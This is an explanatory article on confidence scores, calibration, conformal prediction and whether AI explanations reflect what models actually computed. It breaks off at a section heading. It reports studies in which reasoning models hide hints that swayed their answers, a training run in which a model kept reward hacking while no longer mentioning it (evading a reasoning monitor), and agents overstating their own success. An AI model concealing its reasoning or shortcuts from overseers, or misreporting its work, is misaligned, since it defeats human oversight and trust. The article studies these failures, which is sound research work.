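In selective prediction, the system keeps an answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects it, for example by deferring to a person. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes the result in terms of coverage (the share of cases the system keeps) and selective risk (the error rate among those cases). A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage.

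To draw the curve, researchers rank the cases by confidence and lower the threshold one case at a time. Here is an invented example with ten cases:

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.93 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.86 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.82 | right | 60% | 17% |
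| 7 | 0.78 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.72 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.46 | right | 100% | 20% |

Average confidence is 0.80 and eight of the ten answers are right, so confidence matches accuracy on average. If a person checks the two answers with the lowest confidence, they catch one error, and the error rate falls from 20% across all ten answers to 12.5% among the remaining eight. To catch the second error, which has a confidence of 0.90, they would have to check seven answers in total. The right answer has the higher score in ten of the 16 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.625.

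A threshold of 0.93 leaves no errors in this table, but it also leaves only three cases, which are far too few to rely on. Even if the true error rate were 63%, all three answers would be right about 5% of the time. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) therefore tests a triage system using an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the cases the system clears, instead of the observed rate.

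AUROC also doesn't measure how often the model is right. Averaging selective risk over the whole curve does take accuracy into account, but Traub and colleagues object that it gives confident errors too much weight. In the table, the error at 0.90 adds about five times as much to the average as the one at 0.60. Traub and colleagues prefer to divide the number of errors among the accepted answers by the number of all cases, including the rejected ones. For a user looking at an answer that the system has kept, selective risk is still the relevant figure. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take, and so on the people involved as much as on the score.

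### Where the scores come from

A confidence score can come from a model's output probabilities, a comparison of several models or answers, the confidence the model states in words, or its internal values. Each source can fail, for example when a model is asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, but some language models answer G12C on one attempt and G12D on the next. Another model might have learned the wrong answer from its training data and give it every time.

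**Output probabilities** cost almost nothing, because the model computes them anyway. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest one serves as the confidence. A language model gives a probability to each token, or piece of a word, and the probability of an answer y to a question x is the product

p(y | x) = Π p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Researchers often adjust for length, since long answers otherwise get low values. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities at all.

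Guo and colleagues found that larger, more accurate image classifiers were overconfident, while a small older one was not. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by one number chosen on labelled cases. This lowers overconfident scores without changing any answer, but the labelled cases must resemble those the system will be used on. A single prediction also offers signals other than raw confidence. In *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023) checked whether each detection from a person detector contained features a person should have, which improved the detector's precision by about 20%.

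A language model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer, which makes it look uncertain even when it is confident. The model that has learned G12D has the opposite fault of giving the wrong answer a high probability.

Measuring **disagreement between models** requires training and running several of them. It reveals only the errors they do not share, as with the networks that monitored the bleed detector, and models trained on similar text may all have learned G12D. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict the outcome of coding tasks before any work began. All three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these unanimous predictions were correct.

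**Agreement between repeated answers** needs just one model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known version to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The method samples ten answers to a question. A language model then checks whether each pair of answers entail each other, and software groups those that mean the same thing. The semantic entropy is

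SE = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x),

where P(c | x) is the probability of meaning c. A simpler version uses the share of samples with that meaning. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If seven say G12C and three say G12D, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The method requires generating ten extra answers and comparing their meanings. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that small samples also give coarse scores. Answers can also be grouped incorrectly. In one case, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and reported uncertainty about a correct answer. The main weakness, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method does not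 detect consistent errors. If all ten answers are G12D, the entropy is 0, which indicates the lowest possible uncertainty even if G12D is wrong.

**Stated confidence** is a number or phrase that the model gives when asked how sure it is. It adds only a few tokens and works with any model, but it can depend on how the question is phrased. It need not match the model's internal probabilities, and a model that has learned G12D will probably state high confidence in it.

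Whether a model's stated confidence predicts correctness better than other measures depends on the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with semantic entropy for GLM-4.7, an open-weight model working as a research agent. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC on hard web searches (0.915 against 0.844) but a lower one on expert-level exam questions (0.744 against 0.822). *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) examined the confidence expressed in the wording of answers and found that token probabilities and semantic uncertainty were better at separating right answers from wrong ones on every dataset.

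**Probes** are small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal values. They take little compute to run, but they need access to the model and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. A probe could detect the consistent G12D error without a second model for comparison, but only if its training examples include similar errors. Farquhar and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.687, and it performed worse when tested on questions from a different dataset than its training questions.

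Newer methods combine sources. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) trained a system on both internal values and stated reasoning, and it reached an AUROC of 0.878 on mathematics. Stated confidence alone gave 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.584 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison favours the new system because it was trained on one of the three test collections, while the commercial models had no special training for the task.

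### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks for help

Conformal prediction turns unreliable scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to decide when a robot should consult a person. For example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes next steps, software adds "an option not listed here", and the model's output probabilities give each option a score. The robot discards options that score below a cut-off. If exactly one remains, it acts; otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

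The cut-off comes from N calibration cases in which people have labelled the right option. For each case, the method records κ = 1 − (score of the right option), which is high when the model gave the right option a low score. It then sorts these values from lowest to highest and picks the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where ε is the tolerated failure rate. This value, q̂, is the calibration quantile. At run time, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. With 400 calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, q̂ is the 341st value. If that value is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that scores 0.3 or more.

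The guarantee is that

P(right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 400, its κ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st calibration value is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. The argument requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If a robot is calibrated in one kitchen and then moved to another, the new cases may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the guarantee then fails without warning.

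The model's scores don't have to be accurate for the robot to meet its target, but inaccurate scores make it ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which favoured certain option letters, the plan was right in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%. However, the robot would have needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better-suited model.

The 85% is an average over cases, so it isn't guaranteed for an ambiguous instruction. If four in five instructions are clear and the set always contains the right option for those, the method can meet its target while including the right option for only a quarter of the ambiguous ones (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 25% = 85%). If the only option left in the set is wrong, the robot acts on it without asking.

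The basic guarantee also averages over calibration sets, some of which will be unrepresentative. Ren and colleagues compensate by calibrating to a stricter failure rate, so that the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 400 calibration cases and a target of 15%, the stricter rate is roughly 11%. In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so they can't treat the steps as separate cases. They calibrate on whole sequences instead, using the lowest score that the right option received at any step.

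In a real office kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time with help and 62% without it. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% under a simpler rule with the same success rate. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan, and the guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The experiments also assumed that the person always answered correctly.

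*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a later study of agents that ask for clarification, tested three methods based on agents' stated confidence in their own actions. All three overestimated the success rate. The scores were still useful for ranking cases, but could not be used as probabilities without recalibration. Conformal calibration could account for this kind of inflation, as long as the agent's new tasks resembled the labelled ones.

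### Measurements on current language models

Developers publish little about calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who each test particular tasks.

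Some newer models are better calibrated than their predecessors. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069, compared with 0.124 for Opus 4.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086, compared with 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, had an ECE of 0.344 and was right only 55% of the time. The most accurate models were not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, at 83%, but a human tester had the lowest calibration error.

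Discrimination varies more with the task and with when the model is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models gave before and after solving a problem. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. The gain was much smaller for factual recall, perhaps because working through a problem produces evidence about the answer that recalling a fact does not. On these mathematics problems, Sonnet's advance scores would not have helped a system decide which questions to send to a person.

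On some judgements, confidence is uninformative even after the model has answered. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on attributing answers to authors of different ages. For five of them, stated confidence either had no useful relation to correctness or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high score was a better clue to which model had answered than to whether it was right. This is a case study of one unusual task, but users cannot easily tell whether their own task is more like mathematics or this one.

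Stated confidence can also fall much less than accuracy when questions get harder. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models with rewards for calibrated confidence, then compared their results on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Calibration can fail when a system moves to a new setting, even if discrimination does not change. Suppose half of all answers are right in the original setting, and answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. That score is then four times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If only one answer in five is right in the new setting, and the distributions of scores among right and wrong answers stay the same, an answer with a score of 0.8 will be right only half the time. AUROC would not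 change, so a test of discrimination alone would not reveal the problem.

### Agents and long tasks

An agent can take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, so a warning of failure would be useful both during the work and after it. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether a model could give such a warning. For each of 100 software tasks, they asked the model to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed, or had succeeded.

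| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were badly overconfident, and seeing the finished code did not help them tell good solutions from bad ones. If anything, they were better at this before the work began, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts from how hard the task is.

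Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so it didn't help tell them apart. A standard statistical recalibration of the original scores did better, with an ECE of 0.01. But a recalibrated score with an AUROC of 0.58 is still a poor guide to which patches a person should check. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered estimates more for failing patches, which would be a real improvement if it held up in a larger test.

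Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, so an observer would have learned almost nothing from the drop.

Li and colleagues obtained a much better result at the end of long research tasks. Five open-weight models searched the web for hard-to-find facts and answered expert-level questions, stating their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the tasks, no signal the researchers tested exceeded 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Combining several signals did not help.

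The reason seems to be that agents often change approach. In one set of web searches, the agent did so at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Low confidence halfway through may refer to an approach that the agent is about to drop, and high confidence to one that will fail. Confidence became more informative after the last change. Li and colleagues therefore recommend waiting for the final score and restarting the task if it is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. This suits web searches, which are easy to repeat, but not tasks in which the agent's early steps send money or delete files.

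The two studies disagree about final scores, and the type of task may explain much of the disagreement. A research agent can often check its answer against every clue in the question, while a patch can look complete and still fail a test that the reviewer cannot see. The studies also used different models and methods, so their results do not isolate the cause. More computation may not fix overconfidence, since *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their own results on long, specialised tasks and that more reasoning had virtually no effect on this.

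### How preference training affects stated confidence

Many developers train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models' stated confidence covered a wide range before this training but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

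They traced the change to the reward models. When they attached a random confidence score to each response, the reward models consistently rated the same response higher with a high confidence score than with a low one, even if the response was bad. Training against such a reward teaches a model to state high confidence whether or not its answer is likely to be right. In their main experiments, standard preference training generally improved accuracy but worsened both calibration and discrimination.

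One of their remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Another corrects the reward during training:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the reward for the response without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of rewards, s is the stated confidence and w sets the strength of the correction. High confidence thus earns a bonus on a better-than-average response and a penalty on a worse one. On school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model reduced one model's ECE by 6.44 percentage points compared with standard training and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. These were small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods also use the reward in place of correctness, so a wrong answer that people find persuasive could still teach high confidence.

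Preference training can also distort output probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes an explanation, preference collapse, in which the model concentrates probability on the preferred kind of answer and neglects alternatives that may be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

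Training that rewards correct answers, common for reasoning models, has more mixed effects. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning produced poor confidence before reasoning but the most useful confidence after it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) showed that adding a reward for calibration can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose, because low confidence in a wrong answer counts as good calibration. The paper also sets out conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

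### What readers infer from the wording

Most users never see a confidence score and have to judge from the text whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information users lose by not seeing a score. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which participants did not see.

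Internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.751 for GPT-3.5, 0.746 for PaLM 2 and 0.781 for a version of GPT-4o, compared with 0.589, 0.602 and 0.592 for people reading the explanations. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from their ordinary prose. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

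Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot errors. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Readers were appropriately less confident when a response included phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. This result came from a simulation that filtered existing data, and no group of participants saw only matched wording.

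Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgements about the model but did not make their own answers more accurate. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer did not give them the knowledge to correct it. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

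## Whether an explanation reports what the system did

A low confidence score can show a radiologist that a mark on a scan is doubtful, but not what went wrong. An explanation gives reasons for the output that the radiologist can examine. It is faithful if those reasons produced the output and convincing if people find them reasonable, and it can easily be one without the other. Suppose a detector marks a scan because of a streak left by the scanner at the edge of the image, while the accompanying text describes a small bright spot near the centre. The text may be convincing, but a radiologist who studies the spot will not be examining what caused the mark.

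### How systems produce explanations

Feature weights give each part of an input a number for its importance to the output. They appear as a heat map on an image or as highlighted words in a text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate them. Software can hide one part of the input at a time, run the model again and record how much the output changes. It can calculate gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input value. It can also fit a simple model to the real one's behaviour on similar inputs and use the simple model's weights. Some methods use attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much it draws on one word while processing another.

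Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a feature over all combinations of the other features:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present.

These methods all use the actual model, but they can disagree even when each works correctly. Suppose a detector marks a scan if it finds a bright spot or a swollen region, and this scan has both. Hiding only one changes nothing, so the hiding method gives each a weight of 0, while each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the detector instead required both features, hiding either would remove the mark, so each would have a weight of 1, but the Shapley values would still be 0.5. A radiologist who saw only the Shapley values could not tell whether the mark would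 still hold if the bright spot were ruled out. Sun notes a related gap in a fact-checking example, where the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, but weights for single words can't show that match.

Some systems explain an output by showing similar past cases. A system that reads medical scans, for example, may compare its internal features for a new scan with those for stored scans, then display the closest ones with their known diagnoses. If a system decides by a vote among its nearest stored cases, those cases did produce the output. A neural network does not consult stored cases when it runs, so the retrieved scans show only which scans it represents similarly to the new one.

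A decision tree works by applying tests in order, so a rule such as "mark any spot above this size and brightness" is an exact account of what it does. Engineers can also fit a small tree to a neural network's outputs and present the tree's rules as an explanation of the network. If the tree and the network agree on 95% of scans, the rules give a different output from the network's on the other 5%.

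A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, as in "Without the bright spot, the detector would not have marked the scan." If software found the change by editing the scan and running the detector again, the statement is true of the detector. There may be many such changes, though, and the one shown may not be the one that matters medically. If a language model writes what would have changed its answer and nobody runs the altered case, the statement is only a prediction.

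Written rationales have the weakest link to what the system computed. A language model writes one after its answer, and it can produce fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before answering, has a stronger link because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. But the model also processes the question directly, so it can use information that never appears in the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who examined models' internal values and found that models often commit to an answer and then continue writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

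### Why convincing explanations can do harm

Researchers often judge explanations by how reasonable they look, which they call plausibility (unrelated to the plausibility checks described earlier). They usually measure it by the overlap between the features in the explanation and those that people consider important, such as the area of an image that both highlight. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues against this practice in explainable AI (XAI). It cites a review in which 68 of the 181 papers that quantitatively tested a new explanation method used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

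The paper first objects that people and networks make decisions differently, so a human explanation can't be used to check whether a network's is correct. A heat map that matches a doctor's would be faithful only if the network had used the same features as the doctor. The paper also objects that choosing explanation methods by their resemblance to human reasoning makes wrong outputs look reasonable too. This can happen even with faithful methods, because one output may have several fairly faithful explanations and developers can pick the most persuasive. Less faithful methods leave more room for manipulation. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations that hid the real basis of an unfair bail model's decisions led 47 law students to trust the model more.

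The paper proves that if an explanation's persuasiveness is unrelated to whether the output is right, a person and an AI system together can't be more accurate than the better of the two alone. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a person accepts a share r of the outputs, regardless of whether they are right, and uses their own answer for the rest. If acceptance is also unrelated to whether the person would have been right, the accuracy of the pair is

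A_pair = r · A_AI + (1 − r) · A_person,

which is a weighted average and so cannot exceed the larger of the two. With an AI system that is right 90% of the time, a person who is right 80% of the time and an acceptance rate of 70%, the pair is right 87% of the time.

Suppose the person accepts 95% of the right outputs but only 40% of the wrong ones, and their own answers are right 80% of the time in both groups. The pair is then right 93.9% of the time, better than either alone. If more convincing explanations raised acceptance of the wrong outputs to 95% too, the pair's accuracy would fall to 89.5%, slightly below the AI system's own. The paper therefore recommends judging explanations by whether they look more reasonable for right outputs than for wrong ones. Explanations that do would help people detect errors, as a confidence score with good discrimination does.

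However, people cannot use an explanation to detect errors if they cannot follow it. A complete record of a network's internal values would be faithful, but a radiologist with only a few minutes could not use it. Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust*, defend plausible, everyday explanations for people without technical knowledge, especially when they first use a system or when it behaves unexpectedly. They accept that such explanations are approximate and can be untrue, and recommend designs that let users question them.

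These positions are partly compatible, because people can understand an explanation without finding its reasons good. The 2023 paper uses the example of a classifier that distinguishes bees from flies. Readers learn little from a heat map over an unclear region, but a caption identifying the region as a flower shows them that the classifier relied on the background, a poor way to recognise a bee. The captioned explanation would score badly on resemblance to human reasoning, yet it gives readers a good reason to doubt the output.

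### Changing the input or the stated reason

Researchers usually do not know the true cause of an output, so they cannot compare an explanation with it directly. Instead, they test what the explanation implies about other inputs. For a heat map, they can hide the highlighted region and see whether the output changes more than when they hide a random region of the same size. A scan with a blank patch is unlike the training data, however, so the output may change because of the patch itself.

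*Position* (2026) sets out a similar test for written reasoning. Researchers alter the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. If a model advises against a drug because of poor kidney function, for example, they can ask again with normal kidney results. If the advice stays the same, kidney function was not decisive. It may still have contributed, since another factor could have been enough on its own, as with the detector that needed only one of two features.

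In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this approach for behaviour they had not planted. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a second model looks for something unexpected. An agent then runs five to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. A separate judge assesses how well the results support the proposed explanation.

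In one case, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B described a short function as returning whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as limits. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which is strong evidence that the names caused it. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", a cause few readers would have guessed from the story. With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

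Karvonen and colleagues do not assume the written explanations are correct, because many are probably incomplete. They rely only on the measured effects of the edits, which they also used to evaluate three tools that describe a model's internal activations. A predictor model read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs explicitly identified the feature as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Information from inside a model can therefore be accurate without explaining the output.

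A full investigation costs $1 to $2. A user can run a smaller version on their own case by changing one detail of the prompt and asking again. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single changed answer is only weak evidence that the detail mattered.

### Planting a hint

When researchers don't know what caused a model's answer, they can introduce a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should acknowledge it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of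 the time.

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several flagship releases from late 2025 and early 2026. The test had 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. The faithfulness rate is

(switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

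Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each model's reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. It judged that the reasoning did so 69.7% of the time overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models.

A second method gave a higher overall rate of 82.6%. It counted reasoning as faithful if it contained certain phrases associated with the hint, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods also ranked the hints differently. The table omits the sixth kind of hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list and rarely changed the models' answers.

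| Hint in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor supposedly favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader supposedly expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
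| Someone supposedly obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint ranks highest by phrase search but second from the bottom with Claude as the judge. A likely reason is that models often mention the professor while presenting their answer as the result of independent reasoning. The phrase search counts any mention, whereas Claude looked for reliance on the hint. A published faithfulness rate therefore means little without its definition of acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8% with Claude as the judge, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, looser judging and possible updates to the model, so the higher score is not evidence that reasoning has become more faithful.

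People who see only the final answer get much less information. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted wrong answer. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they appeared in 93.0% of the reasoning texts and in none of the 819 answers. The search may have overcounted acknowledgements in the reasoning, because its keywords included common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent". If so, the share of cases with no real acknowledgement anywhere is higher than 11.8%.

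Even an accurate rate from such a test is an average, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning given for a particular answer is faithful. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows which hints a prompt contains.

### When written reasoning becomes a training target

Training can make a model's reasoning less faithful by discouraging the model from writing about what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of an accident of this kind. During training, models sometimes reward hack, earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For instance, a program might recognise the test cases and return the expected results without solving the general problem. In one training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

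Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

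In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the mentions to stop. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the training did not distinguish between the two. Suspicious words were a useful warning sign only while nothing discouraged the model from writing them. Any signal can become unreliable once it is a training target. Preference training had a similar effect on stated confidence when reward models favoured confident answers, and rewarding explanations for looking reasonable carries the same risk. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write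 in their reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it faithful. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Training models on the results of experiments may work better than training them on wording. *Position* proposes using faithfulness tests themselves as training objectives. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and obtained the correct answers by rerunning the models. The models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source and questions with planted hints, but training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. A model can still learn to pass one kind of test without becoming more faithful in general. Karvonen and colleagues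 cite a method studied by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions.

### Checking the stated reasons against the world

An unfaithful explanation can still expose an error if it makes claims that a reader can check. Suppose the text beside a marked scan says the bright spot has the density of fresh blood. Fresh blood usually measures below about 100 Hounsfield units, the CT scale for density, while calcium is often well above that. If the radiologist measures the spot at 180, the stated reason is false, whatever happened inside the network, and the mark needs another justification. Similarly, a programmer who ran the function that Gemma misdescribed would soon see it return 10 or 11, and could reject the description without knowing that the names of the inputs had caused the mistake.

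Faithfulness hardly matters for some outputs, such as a valid proof, which establishes its conclusion even if the model first reached it another way. Most explanations support their outputs less completely, so a user learns less from finding that a stated reason is true than from finding that it is false. For example, a density of 60 would fit both fresh blood and a normal vein. Checking the stated reasons also cannot reveal a cause that the explanation omits, such as the streak at the edge of the scan, which could set off the detector again on the next patient.

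## Whether explanations help people catch errors

When an AI system marks a scan and explains the mark in text, the explanation can help a radiologist catch a false mark, but only if the radiologist takes the time to check its claims against the image. The explanation may instead make the radiologist more willing to accept marks in general, including false ones. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI system was right and cases where it was wrong.

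### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose a person makes the final decision between two possible answers, such as "bleed" and "no bleed". Overriding a wrong output then always gives the right answer, so the person's accuracy is

A = p · f + (1 − p) · o,

where p is the share of outputs that are right, f is the share of right outputs that the person follows, and o is the share of wrong outputs that the person overrides. If an explanation makes people agree more often whether or not the output is right, f rises by some amount d and o falls by the same amount. Accuracy then changes by (2p − 1)d, which is a gain whenever the system is right more than half the time.

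Here is an invented example with a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases:

| | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs overridden | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Explanation that only increases agreement | 85% | 25% | 73% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 70% | 85% | 73% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by nine points. With the first, people miss 15 of the 20 errors, three more than they would without an explanation, while with the second they miss only three. The system is right 80% of the time, so agreeing with it more often can help users who are less accurate than it is, but doing so doesn't make them better at catching its errors.

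### Experiments in which agreement rose

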